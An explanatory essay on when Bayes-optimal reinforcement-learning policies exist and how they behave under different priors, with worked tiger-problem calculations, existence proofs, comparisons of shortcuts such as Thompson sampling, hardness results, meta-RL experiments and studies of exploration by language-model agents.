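# Bayes-optimal policies under any prior, and when an uninformative prior still gives good behaviour

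## The claim and the problem used to test it

Bayesian reinforcement learning is a way to build systems that must act while it is still uncertain which world they are in. The designer assigns a probability to each world the system might meet. The system then acts to do as well as possible on average across those worlds, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) traces the first work of this kind to control engineering in the early 1960s. Everything such a system does depends on the starting probabilities, which the designer has to choose. A designer who knows a great deal can build that knowledge into them, but the choice is harder for one who knows very little and wants the probabilities to reflect that.

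### The basic terms

The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, such as a robot or a program, and the *environment* is everything it acts on and observes. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that measures how good the outcome was. A *discount factor* γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90 per cent as much as an immediate one. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards over a run. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that the expected return equals the expected sum of undiscounted rewards in a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, or 1 per cent when γ = 0.99.

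A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action, or to a distribution over actions. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return in an environment that the agent does not fully know at the start.

The *prior* is the agent's probabilities over possible environments or rewards before it sees any data, and the *posterior* is its probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescaling the results so they sum to one.

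"Best policy" can mean two things. A *Bayes-optimal policy* has the highest expected return averaged over environments under the agent's own prior. A *truly optimal policy* has the highest expected return in the actual environment. *Regret* is the return of the truly optimal policy minus the agent's return. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that even a Bayes-optimal agent generally has some regret, because it may have to use some actions to gather information.

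Some agents receive no reward signal and can learn only from recordings of a competent demonstrator. In *imitation learning*, the agent learns a policy by copying the demonstrator's actions. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent infers from the demonstrator's behaviour which rewards the demonstrator was pursuing, and can then plan for those rewards itself.

### The claim

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, proposed a method that combines inverse reinforcement learning with Bayes-optimal planning, for cases where the demonstrator can see something the learner cannot. A demonstrator who already knows where everything is never stops to look around, so the recordings don't show how heavily to penalise looking around, and the designer has to supply that information as a prior. Vuorio and colleagues write that this prior "could be arbitrarily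 uninformative", because "our method learns the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior". After an experiment with a range of priors, they again write that the method learns the Bayes-optimal policy "irrespective of the prior supplied".

The claim is narrower than its wording suggests, because the prior in question covers only the reward of information-gathering actions that no demonstration shows. In the same passage, Vuorio and colleagues say that the problem has no solution without prior information about the cost of exploring. The designer must therefore supply a prior, but it may contain almost no information. Whether these two statements are consistent depends on how one interprets the claim, and there are at least three possible interpretations.

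The weakest claim is that an optimal policy exists for every prior, which is a theorem under mild conditions. Leike and Hutter (2015) give one set of such conditions in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*: rewards are bounded, the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Under those conditions, an optimal policy exists for every environment in a very broad class, including mixtures that average over all the others.

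A proof that a policy exists does not show that training will find it. The word "learns" in the quoted sentence implies that a training method does find the Bayes-optimal policy, whatever the prior, and that is an empirical claim. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper that shares a lead author with the one making the claim, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) state that exact solutions are out of reach for all but the simplest models. Vuorio and colleagues say much the same in an appendix, and in their experiments they train a neural network to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. How close such a network comes can be measured on problems small enough to have a known exact answer. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) ran comparisons of that kind in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. Their conventionally trained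 agents reached optimal policies on many tasks but struggled on harder ones that required actively seeking information.

The strongest claim, that a Bayes-optimal agent behaves well whatever its prior, is false without further conditions. Leike and Hutter constructed priors that give positive weight to every environment a computer could simulate, yet under which a Bayes-optimal agent behaves terribly. One of them puts a high probability on a world where any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent then sticks to that policy, however foolish it is, as long as the policy's expected reward is not too close to zero. Because it never departs from the policy, it never collects the evidence that would show this belief to be wrong.

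Vuorio and colleagues do not assert this strongest version. They say that the agent's value will depend on its uncertainty, and they leave the design of priors to practitioners. But a casual reader is likely to take away the strongest version, because "uninformative", a word with several competing meanings, sounds like it means "harmless".

### The tiger problem

An agent faces two closed doors, one with gold behind it and the other with a tiger. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, opening the door with the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. It can listen as often as it likes, and the run ends when it opens a door. The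 discount factor is 0.99. Vuorio and colleagues used these rules and numbers.

Opening a door at random has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. A single growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85. This still does not justify opening the right-hand door, which has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Growls from opposite sides cancel out, so the agent only needs to remember how many more growls it has heard from one side than from the other.

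| Lead of one side over the other | Probability that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward from opening the opposite door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 |

With a lead of two, opening a door has an expected return of about 6.7, but listening again raises it to about 7.7. With a lead of three, the agent should stop listening, since opening is worth 9.4 and one more listen could lead to at most 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to listen until one side leads by three, which takes a little over four listens on average and has an expected return of about 4.9. The truly optimal policy opens the right door at once and receives 10. The Bayes-optimal agent's average regret is thus about 5, because it doesn't know at the start where the tiger is.

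The tiger problem predates its use with demonstrations. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, introduced it as "a modified version of a classic problem". Their rules differ from those above in that the game continues after a door is opened, with the tiger placed behind a random door. Listening therefore also delays the next round, and the policy they computed opens a door as soon as the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. As they made the tiger less dangerous, the best policy listened only once before opening a door, and eventually not at all. Kuo and colleagues kept the payoffs of 10, −100 and −1 for their tests of trained agents, and added a harder variant in which the tiger can change sides while the agent is still listening.

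Part of the problem's appeal is that it is small enough to check by hand. It is also relevant to learning from demonstrations, because an expert who can see through the doors walks straight to the gold without listening. The recordings therefore never show listening, which is the action a newcomer most needs.

### What the agent can be ignorant of

The obvious unknown is which door hides the tiger. A flat prior gives the two doors even odds, which is correct here because the tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. Little would change if the true odds were different, because the problem is symmetric and the policy above earns the same 4.9 on average whichever door hides the tiger. A single growl can mislead the agent, but on average growls move its probabilities towards the truth.

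The agent could also be unsure how reliable its hearing is. Under the usual rules, it knows the figure is 0.85. Kaelbling and colleagues found that in the repeated game, lowering the reliability to 0.65 raises the lead required before opening a door from two to five. Suppose that in the single-door game an agent assumes 0.85 when the truth is 0.65, and opens a door at a lead of three. It will meet the tiger in about one run in seven, not the one in nearly two hundred it expected. An agent with a prior over reliability has some protection, because the growls are evidence of how reliable its hearing is. Two in a row come from the same side 74.5 per cent of the time at a reliability of 0.85, and 54.5 per cent of the time at 0.65. The agent may need many growls to tell the difference, and each one it listens for reduces its reward.

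The remaining unknown, and the one the claim is about, is the reward for listening. In the set-up of Vuorio and colleagues, the agent never observes its rewards, so however often it listens, its probabilities for this reward stay as the designer set them. Only the average of the prior affects its planning. They write the reward for listening as *k* times 10, where 10 is the value of the gold, and let *k* range from −10 to just below 1, so a listen could be as bad as meeting the tiger or nearly as good as finding the gold.

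Suppose the designer knows nothing about *k* and spreads the prior evenly over that whole range. The average of *k* is then −4.5, and the agent plans as though each listen carried a penalty of 45. Listening once and then opening the more promising door has an expected return of about −51, compared with −45 for opening a door at random. The Bayes-optimal policy under this prior is therefore to open a door at random, without listening, and to meet the tiger half the time. Vuorio and colleagues describe the same tendency in general terms, with the agent going back to simply copying the demonstrator as *k* falls towards the bottom of its range. Finding the random-door policy takes no clever training. In the real environment, where the penalty for a listen is 1, this policy scores 50 points less on average than listening until one side leads by three.

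## Why every prior has a Bayes-optimal policy

An agent that opens a door at random can be Bayes-optimal because Bayes-optimality compares policies only under the agent's own prior. Under mild conditions, every prior has a policy that is best by this measure. The proof treats the agent's beliefs as part of its state, so uncertainty about which world it is in becomes another chance event to plan around, like the roll of a die.

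### Turning learning into planning

The standard model of a decision problem is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there. When the agent knows all the probabilities, finding the best policy is a *planning* problem, which takes calculation but no data. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), the calculation takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

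When the agent doesn't know the probabilities, the best action in a state can depend on what the agent has learned so far. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, illustrates this with a branching maze. Suppose the path forks in two ten times, giving 1,024 dead ends, with a reward equally likely to be at any one of them. The agent can return to the start from a dead end. If its policy depends only on its current position and always picks the same turn there, it reaches the same dead end every time, so it finds the reward with probability 1/1,024. An agent that remembers which dead ends it has ruled out and avoids them is certain to find the reward, given time to try them all.

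The solution is to put what the agent has learned into the state. In a *Bayes-adaptive decision process*, the state pairs the environment's ordinary state with the agent's current posterior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this pair a hyper-state and attribute the model to Duff (2002). In *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2024), Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues credit Martin (1967) with planning methods that solve it.

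An action in this larger problem changes both halves of the pair. The agent calculates the probability of each outcome by averaging its probability under each possible environment, weighted by the posterior. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule determines the new posterior exactly. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use the example of an online shop that suggests products to a customer, who may buy, keep browsing or check out. Suppose the shop represents its beliefs as counts of 2 for buying, 5 for browsing and 1 for checking out. The probability of a purchase is then 2/8. If the customer buys, the counts become 3, 5 and 1, and the probability rises to 3/9. The shop can calculate this change before it makes the suggestion.

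Nothing in the larger problem is unknown in the way the original environment was. The agent knows its own beliefs, and it knows how every possible observation would change them. Learning has become planning, and the usual equation of planning, the *Bellman equation*, applies. Write *h* for the history of everything the agent has done and seen, *a* for an action, and *e* for what the environment returns. The best achievable expected return from *h* onwards is

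*V*(*h*) = max over *a* of { *r*(*h*, *a*) + γ Σₑ *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*) *V*(*hae*) }

Here *r*(*h*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward and *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of *e*, both averaged over environments with the posterior weights. *V*(*hae*) is the value of the history after one more step. The equation can be written equivalently in terms of histories or beliefs, because the prior and the history together determine the posterior. A policy that picks a maximising action after every history is Bayes-optimal.

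In the equation, an observation can help only by leading to better choices later, and so to a higher *V*(*hae*), because there is no separate bonus for gaining information. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes an agent that instead ignores reward and maximises the information it expects to gain. In the tiger problem, such an agent could open a door at once, since meeting the tiger reveals its location just as well as finding the gold does. A Bayes-optimal agent listens only while the expected benefit of a better choice of door outweighs the penalty for listening.

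### Why a best policy exists

The Bellman equation describes an optimal policy but does not show that one exists. For every policy there could be a better one, so that none is optimal. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that an optimal policy exists when there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Leike and Hutter later used the same conditions.

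Their theorem concerns a single environment, whereas a Bayesian agent considers many. But a prior over environments defines one averaged environment, which assigns a probability to each observation after each history. A Bayes-optimal policy is an optimal policy for that averaged environment, so the theorem covers the Bayesian case too.

For a single environment, the argument is roughly this. Take a sequence of policies whose returns approach the highest achievable level. The agent has finitely many actions at the first step, so infinitely many policies in the sequence agree on that step. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do at the second step after each possible observation, and so on. Together, the agreed choices define a policy, and for any number of steps, infinitely many policies in the sequence match it over those steps.

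Discounting ensures that this policy's return is as high as the limit of theirs. At γ = 0.99, everything after step 459 carries less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so the returns of two policies that agree up to that point differ by less than 1 per cent of the possible range. The sequence contains policies that agree with the new one for any given number of steps, so its return equals that limit. In Lattimore and Hutter's terms, the set of policies is compact and the return is a continuous function on it, so some policy achieves the maximum return.

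Without these conditions, a best policy may not exist. If an agent could name any number below 10 and receive it as a reward, no choice would be best, because a slightly larger number would always be available. An example from Lattimore and Hutter's paper shows why discounting matters. At each step the agent can collect a prize or wait, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4, always increasing but staying below 1. Without discounting there is no best policy, because waiting one more step always improves the prize but waiting forever earns nothing. At γ = 0.99 the best policy is to collect after eight or nine waits, which tie at a value of about 0.83.

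The same example shows that the discount has to be consistent over time. An agent that always looks just two steps ahead plans to wait once and then collect. At the next step it makes the same plan, so it never collects. Under consistent discounting, a plan that is best at the start remains best at every later history the agent reaches. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore decide in advance how to respond to every possible observation.

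The proof uses the prior only to define the averaged environment, which need not resemble the real one. The theorem therefore holds whether the prior comes from careful measurements or is wildly wrong.

### The tiger problem by hand

Dropping the discount from the tiger problem shortens the arithmetic without changing the best policy. The general theorem no longer applies directly, but each listen gives a reward of −1, so listening forever is the worst possible plan and only a few candidate policies remain.

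Let *b* be the agent's probability that the gold is behind the more promising door. Opening that door has an expected reward of 10*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 110*b* − 100. This is positive only when *b* exceeds 100/110, or about 91 per cent. If the agent starts from even odds, only the lead matters, so every sensible plan has the form "listen until the lead reaches *n*, then open the door on the other side".

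The average number of listens is the average final lead divided by the average change in the lead per listen. Each growl moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. A plan that stops at a lead of three ends with that lead on the true side 99.5 per cent of the time and on the wrong side otherwise, so the average final lead is about 2.97 towards the true side. Dividing by 0.7 gives 4.24 listens. The other rows of the table use the same method.

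| Lead required before opening | Chance of finding the gold | Average number of listens | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open blind) | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

A lead of three is best, as it was with the discount. Going from two to three takes about 1.6 more listens on average, but the lower risk of meeting the tiger is worth 2.7. Going from three to four takes another 1.5 listens and reduces the risk by an amount worth only 0.5. Larger leads are worse still, because once the lead is three, the penalty for another listen exceeds the most it can gain.

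Working backwards with the Bellman equation gives the same answer. At a lead of two, the next growl comes from the leading side with probability 0.829, and the lead grows to three, which is worth 9.40. Otherwise the lead falls to one, which is worth 6.16. Listening at a lead of two is therefore worth −1 + 0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 × 6.16 = 7.84, compared with 6.68 for opening. At even odds the value is 5.16, which appears as 5.2 in the table.

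Without discounting, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret is 4.8, of which 4.2 comes from listening and 0.6 from the remaining risk of choosing the wrong door. Vuorio and colleagues simplify their explanation of the problem by assuming perfect hearing, so one listen is enough to identify the right door and the undiscounted return is 9. Most of the loss therefore comes from noisy hearing. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of early loss for a racing driver on an unfamiliar track, who loses time in the first run by having to brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is.

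### The same game under a different prior

Suppose the agent starts out 99 per cent sure that the gold is behind the left door. Opening that door at once has an expected return of 110 × 0.99 − 100 = 8.9.

Listening first is worse. The growl comes from the right with probability 0.843, as the agent expects, and opening the left door is then worth 9.8. It comes from the left with probability 0.157, and then opening the left door is worth only 4.0, while listening again could lead to at most 10 − 1 = 9. Listening first is therefore worth at most 0.843 × 9.8 + 0.157 × 9 − 1, or about 8.7. The Bayes-optimal policy under this prior is to open the left door immediately.

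A Bayes-optimal agent gains nothing from information that cannot change its decision, and a single listen before opening could not change it here. Whichever side the growl came from, the left door would still have a probability of either 99.8 or 94.6 per cent of being the better one. The agent would open the same door as before and lose 1 point for listening.

If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, this agent meets it half the time and averages −45 points. That is about 50 points worse than if it had started with a prior of even odds, even though its policy is optimal for the prior it had.

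The damage is not proportional to the error in the prior. An agent that starts out 85 per cent sure of one door acts as if it had already heard a single growl. It keeps listening until, on balance, two more growls support its first opinion or four contradict it. When the doors are in fact equally likely, it averages about 4.1 points, only 1 point below the best possible, because listening lets the evidence correct its prior. An agent that starts out more than about 98.3 per cent sure opens a door without listening, so no evidence can correct its prior first. Here the mistake ends the run, but Leike and Hutter's priors can keep an agent from learning better even in a run that never ends.

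### Thompson sampling and other shortcuts

Many Bayesian agents keep a posterior but do not plan for how it will change. The best known method of this kind is *Thompson sampling*, from 1933. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) describes it as a loop in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, takes the best action for that environment, updates the posterior on the result, and draws again.

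In the tiger problem, every environment that Thompson sampling could draw has the tiger behind a particular door. The best action in such an environment is to open the other door immediately, so Thompson sampling never listens. When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, it averages −45, the same as opening a door at random.

Acting on the most likely environment fails for the same reason. It differs from Thompson sampling only when the odds are uneven. Suppose the agent hears one growl without a penalty for listening, which makes one door 85 per cent likely to hide the gold. An agent that acts on the most likely environment always opens that door, for an expected return of −6.5. Thompson sampling opens it 85 per cent of the time and the other door otherwise, for an expected return of about −18. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps listening and has an expected return of about 6.2.

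*EUBRL* (2025) describes a third shortcut, the *mean MDP*, in which the agent averages over all environments but holds its beliefs fixed while it plans. In the tiger problem, this agent correctly calculates the expected reward for opening each door. But listening appears to give a reward of −1 and change nothing, so this agent also opens a door without listening first.

Guez and colleagues give an example where Thompson sampling does gather information, but slowly. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a reward at one end, but doesn't know which end. The Bayes-optimal policy picks a direction and keeps to it. Thompson sampling draws a new environment at every step, so it changes direction at random. If each end is ten steps away, the Bayes-optimal agent reaches one in ten steps, while Thompson sampling takes 100 on average. Keeping each sampled environment for many steps prevents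 this, but Guez and colleagues show that this version can still do badly when rewards are discounted.

Guez and colleagues also compared the methods on real data about 8,124 mushrooms, of which 51.8 per cent were edible. The agent saw each mushroom's features and chose whether to eat it. An edible mushroom gave a reward of 5 and a poisonous one −15, so eating at random loses about 4.6 per mushroom, while eating none scores zero. An agent that approximated Bayes-optimal planning achieved a positive return even when it started with no labelled examples. Thompson sampling with the same statistical model did worse, and although free labelled examples helped it a great deal, it stayed behind. They suspect that it was too optimistic about risky mushrooms. The result is encouraging for Bayesian planning because the mushrooms did not come from the model the agent assumed.

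Thompson sampling still takes little computation and does well on *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a result by Guha and Munagala for bandits with two machines: averaged over the prior, Thompson sampling picks the worse machine at most twice as often as the best possible policy does. Pulling a lever in a bandit brings both a reward and information about that machine. In the tiger problem, listening brings information but no reward, so an agent that never plans to learn has no reason to listen.

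### The cost of an exact solution

The tiger problem is easy because opposite growls cancel. After 20 listens, an agent could have heard any of 1,048,576 sequences, but they lead to only 21 different beliefs. In most problems, far fewer sequences lead to the same belief. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that an environment with |*S*| states can have |*S*|ᵗ reachable hyper-states after *t* steps, which is a trillion for ten states and twelve steps.

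Two results on planning over beliefs, both cited in *Bayes-CPACE* (2018), suggest that no method avoids this growth in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the optimal policy for a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. This places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that without a limit on the number of steps the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

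Those results cover hidden facts of every kind, including ones that change while the agent acts. Planning can still be hard when the environment is fixed but unknown. *On Planning while Learning* shows that finding a satisfactory plan when the agent doesn't know how its actions affect the environment is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in that class. The plan can also be exponentially long, so even writing it down may be impractical.

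The Bayes-optimal policy is much easier to compute in some special cases. For multi-armed bandits with discounting, Gittins showed in 1979 that an agent can follow the exact Bayes-optimal policy by computing one number for each machine separately and always playing the machine with the highest number. The agent doesn't have to search through combinations of beliefs about all the machines.

*Bayesian Exploration Networks*, by Fellows and colleagues, states that finding a Bayes-optimal policy is always possible with enough computation. This is consistent with the hardness results if "finding" allows a small margin of error. With a discount, an agent loses very little by ignoring everything beyond some distant step, and a computer can in principle solve the shortened problem by checking every history, provided it can compute the averaged probabilities. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below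 1 per cent of the possible range this way means looking 459 steps ahead. With three actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 6⁴⁵⁹ histories of that length, a number with 358 digits. Designers of larger systems therefore search only part of this space or train a network to approximate the answer.

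## How closely trained systems approach Bayes-optimal behaviour

A designer can train a neural network towards a Bayes-optimal policy without programming any beliefs into it. The usual approach is *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which a network trains on many environments until it is good at learning about new ones. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) described an early version.

### The training loop

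1. Draw an environment at random from the prior.
2. Let the network act in it for a fixed number of steps or episodes. At each step the network receives the new observation, its last action and the resulting reward, and updates an internal memory.
3. Add up the rewards from the whole run, and adjust the network's weights so that actions from high-return runs become more likely.
4. Clear the memory, draw another environment, and repeat, often for millions of steps.

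After training, the weights stay fixed, and whatever the network learns about a new environment stays in its memory.

Training tries to maximise the average return over all these draws:

*J*(π) = Σ *p*(*M*) × (expected return of policy π in environment *M*)

Here *p*(*M*) is the probability of drawing environment *M*. Because the network has a memory, its policy can depend on all its inputs so far. A Bayes-optimal policy for the prior *p* maximises this average, so a network that reached the highest possible *J* would be Bayes-optimal.

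The tiger problem shows how this happens without the network applying Bayes' rule. Suppose the simulator runs the problem 2,000 times, with the tiger behind the left door in half of the runs. The first growl comes from the left in about 1,000 runs, and the tiger is on the left in about 850 of those. If the network then opens the right-hand door, it averages about −6.5, the expected reward under Bayes' rule. Nobody gives the network the posterior probability of 0.85, but the frequencies in its training runs match it.

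The sampling distribution is therefore the prior, whatever the designer believes. If the simulator puts the gold behind the left door in 99 per cent of runs, training favours opening that door at once, which is the Bayes-optimal policy for an agent that starts out 99 per cent sure the gold is there.

### Comparisons with exact solutions

Duan and colleagues tested their method on bandits. Each machine gave a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the simulator drew that probability uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared the network with random play, Thompson sampling and an approximation to the Gittins index. The table gives total rewards, averaged over 1,000 problems.

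| Machines | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network could slightly outscore the Gittins index because the index is optimal for discounted runs without a fixed end, and these runs stopped after a set number of pulls. But in the hardest case, the network covered only 88 per cent of the distance from random play to the Gittins score. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method. This network matched the Gittins score, so the network could represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

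Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made a more thorough comparison in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used ten prediction tasks, such as guessing the next flip of a biased coin, and four bandit tasks with two machines each, all with known exact solutions. They trained ten networks per task, with runs of 20 steps, and tested them on 500 runs. The networks' predictions on the prediction tasks and rewards on the bandit tasks were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact Bayes-optimal agents.

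Three of the prediction tasks used the same kind of coin with different priors over its bias. One prior was flat, one favoured coins that nearly always land the same way up, and one gave one of the two outcomes an average probability of about one in six. Separately trained networks came close to the exact agent under each prior. This is direct evidence that training can work for a range of priors, although the tasks were very small. Even at that size, each bandit network took 100 million training steps.

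Mikulik and colleagues also compared the memory of meta-trained agents with that of exact Bayesian agents. An exact agent predicting coin flips needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. They trained another network to translate a meta-trained agent's memory into the exact agent's state, and the translated state produced nearly the same behaviour. Translation in the other direction was less reliable. They suspect that the trained networks, although they behave like Bayesian agents, store unnecessary details such as the order of the flips.

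In the original method, a network has to learn both what to remember and how to act from reward alone. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) separates these two jobs. An *encoder* network turns the run so far into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that represents the environment. A *decoder* network uses that list to predict the states and rewards of the whole run, including those still to come, and the prediction errors train the encoder. A policy network receives the current state and the distribution, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the agent is.

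In one experiment, a trained agent searched a grid of 25 squares for a hidden goal, returning to its starting square after each 15-step episode. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible squares systematically and, from the second episode on, does as well as a policy that knows the goal from the start. The trained agent reached that level in the third episode, on average over 20 training runs. Thompson sampling needed six episodes because it repeatedly picked a possible goal and walked straight to it, crossing squares it had already checked.

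In a harder test, simulated robots had to run in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed. Within its first episode, the trained agent performed almost as well as a policy that was given the direction or speed. But no exact Bayes-optimal policy was available for these tasks, and Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the formal guarantees of some older methods by using deep networks.

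### Learning to seek information

Learning to gather information is harder than learning to use it. Early in training on the tiger problem, a network does not yet respond sensibly to growls, so listening loses 1 point and brings no benefit. Training may therefore discourage listening before the network has learned how to use the growls.

Kuo and colleagues studied this difficulty with a bandit that has eleven machines. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but its payout identifies the best machine. For example, a payout of 0.3 means the third machine is best. A random pull among the first ten pays 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the eleventh. In runs of more than one pull, the best policy gives up an average of 0.85 on the first pull to get 5 on every later one. Conventional meta-reinforcement learning struggled with this task. Agents that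 also learned to predict their observations and rewards, much as in VariBAD, found the optimal policy, probably because prediction trains the network to store the signal before its policy can use it.

*Bayesian Exploration Networks*, by Fellows and colleagues, argues that the earlier Bayesian *model-free* methods could miss the Bayes-optimal policy even with unlimited training. Model-free methods estimate the value of each action directly instead of modelling how the environment works. Some of the earlier methods hold the agent's beliefs fixed while it plans. Others mix policies that would each be optimal if the environment were known. An agent following such a mixture, like one using Thompson sampling, never listens in the tiger problem.

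Fellows and colleagues' counterexample is a repeated tiger problem where the tiger stays put, meeting it gives −500, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that opens a door at random learns immediately where the gold is and collects it from then on. Its expected return is 100 if the first guess is right and −410 if it is wrong, for an average of −155. Even an agent that only listens does better, with a return of −10. They report −27.5 instead of −155, apparently through an arithmetic slip, but the correct figure strengthens their point.

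This counterexample applies to agents that act as if one randomly drawn environment were the true one. An agent could instead average each action's value over the possible environments and take the action with the highest average. It would listen in this example, but for the wrong reason, because these values assume that the agent will know where the tiger is one step later, whatever it does now. If it could also wait, at a penalty of 0.5, it would wait forever instead of listening.

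Fellows and colleagues designed their method to be model-free and still have the Bayes-optimal policy as its ideal result. A network with memory estimates the value of each action from the whole history. Two further networks represent the randomness of outcomes and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. On the tiger problem, the method came close to the exact solution with 20 optimisation steps, but this test used an exact posterior and a hand-coded model of outcomes, so it checked only the value network.

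Another, larger task was search and rescue, with 4 victims and 8 hazards hidden around a 7 × 7 grid. After some training in related simulations, the agent rescued every victim in a new environment. A version without memory hit about ten times as many hazards. The experiment compared the agent only with other learning methods, so it does not show how close the agent came to the Bayes-optimal policy.

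Fellows and colleagues also argue that VariBAD would not be Bayes-optimal even with perfect training, because it represents uncertainty about its short list of numbers but not about the rest of its model. This objection matters less when the designer can sample environments from the intended prior. If the encoder keeps everything relevant from the history, maximising the average return over those samples still leads to the Bayes-optimal policy.

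### Language models

A language model starts work on a maths problem before it is clear which approach will succeed. *Beyond Markovian* describes a way to train such models to try an approach, detect when it is failing and switch to another.

The theoretical argument extends the branching maze described earlier to *T* forks and 2ᵀ dead ends. A policy with memory still has an expected return of 1, but without memory the expected return is 1/2ᵀ. This is because the reward is equally likely to be at any dead end, and the policy's chances of reaching each one on a single trip sum to 1.

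This proof requires enough time to try every dead end. With ten forks, that could take 11,263 steps, including returns to the start. In that time, a memoryless policy that turned at random could make 1,024 trips and would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding the reward. The full exponential gap applies only if the memoryless policy repeats the same path or gets a single trip.

For real maths problems, the training method samples five candidate answers from the model and adds the correct one. Each answer is a hypothesis about which answer earns the reward. A hypothesis's weight depends on the probability the model assigns to that answer and on how well the hypothesis has predicted the rewards so far. The method credits each reasoning step according to its weighted average value across the hypotheses. This is only loosely Bayesian, because the correct answer is always among the hypotheses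 during training.

In a toy problem, a small network received one of three symbols and had to produce it three times in a row within 29 steps. Training used only two of the symbols, and the test used the third. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the two training solutions and failed the test. With Bayes-adaptive training, the network learned to try a new triplet when one had failed, and did well on the test. It learned faster with a more informative prior that limited the hypotheses to the three repeated triplets.

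On four maths benchmarks, the method improved average accuracy over GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, for three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | GRPO | Bayes-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9% | 59.3% |

The gains in accuracy are small, but the smallest model needed up to 50 per cent fewer tokens to solve problems than after GRPO. The results don't show how close the models came to Bayes-optimal reasoning, because nobody knows the exact solution for such tasks.

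Language models tested as agents have often explored too little. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple explore-then-exploit strategies beat the models on every task and with every budget. When the task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, often settled near a local peak and used most of its remaining attempts there.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents choose between a better and a worse peer in each of 50 rounds of delegation. Over 30 runs, a standard bandit algorithm mostly chose the better peer. The language-model agents committed to one peer within a few rounds and kept choosing it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

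Neither result directly measures distance from Bayes-optimal behaviour, because the comparisons were with other exploration strategies. Committing early can be Bayes-optimal under a confident prior, and Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found evidence in *Semantic Bandits* that language models bring such priors to a task. The models explored less when the actions in a bandit problem were given informative text labels. This helped when the labels matched the rewards and severely hurt performance when they did not. The models had learned the labels' associations during their original training on text, so no designer had chosen their prior for the task.

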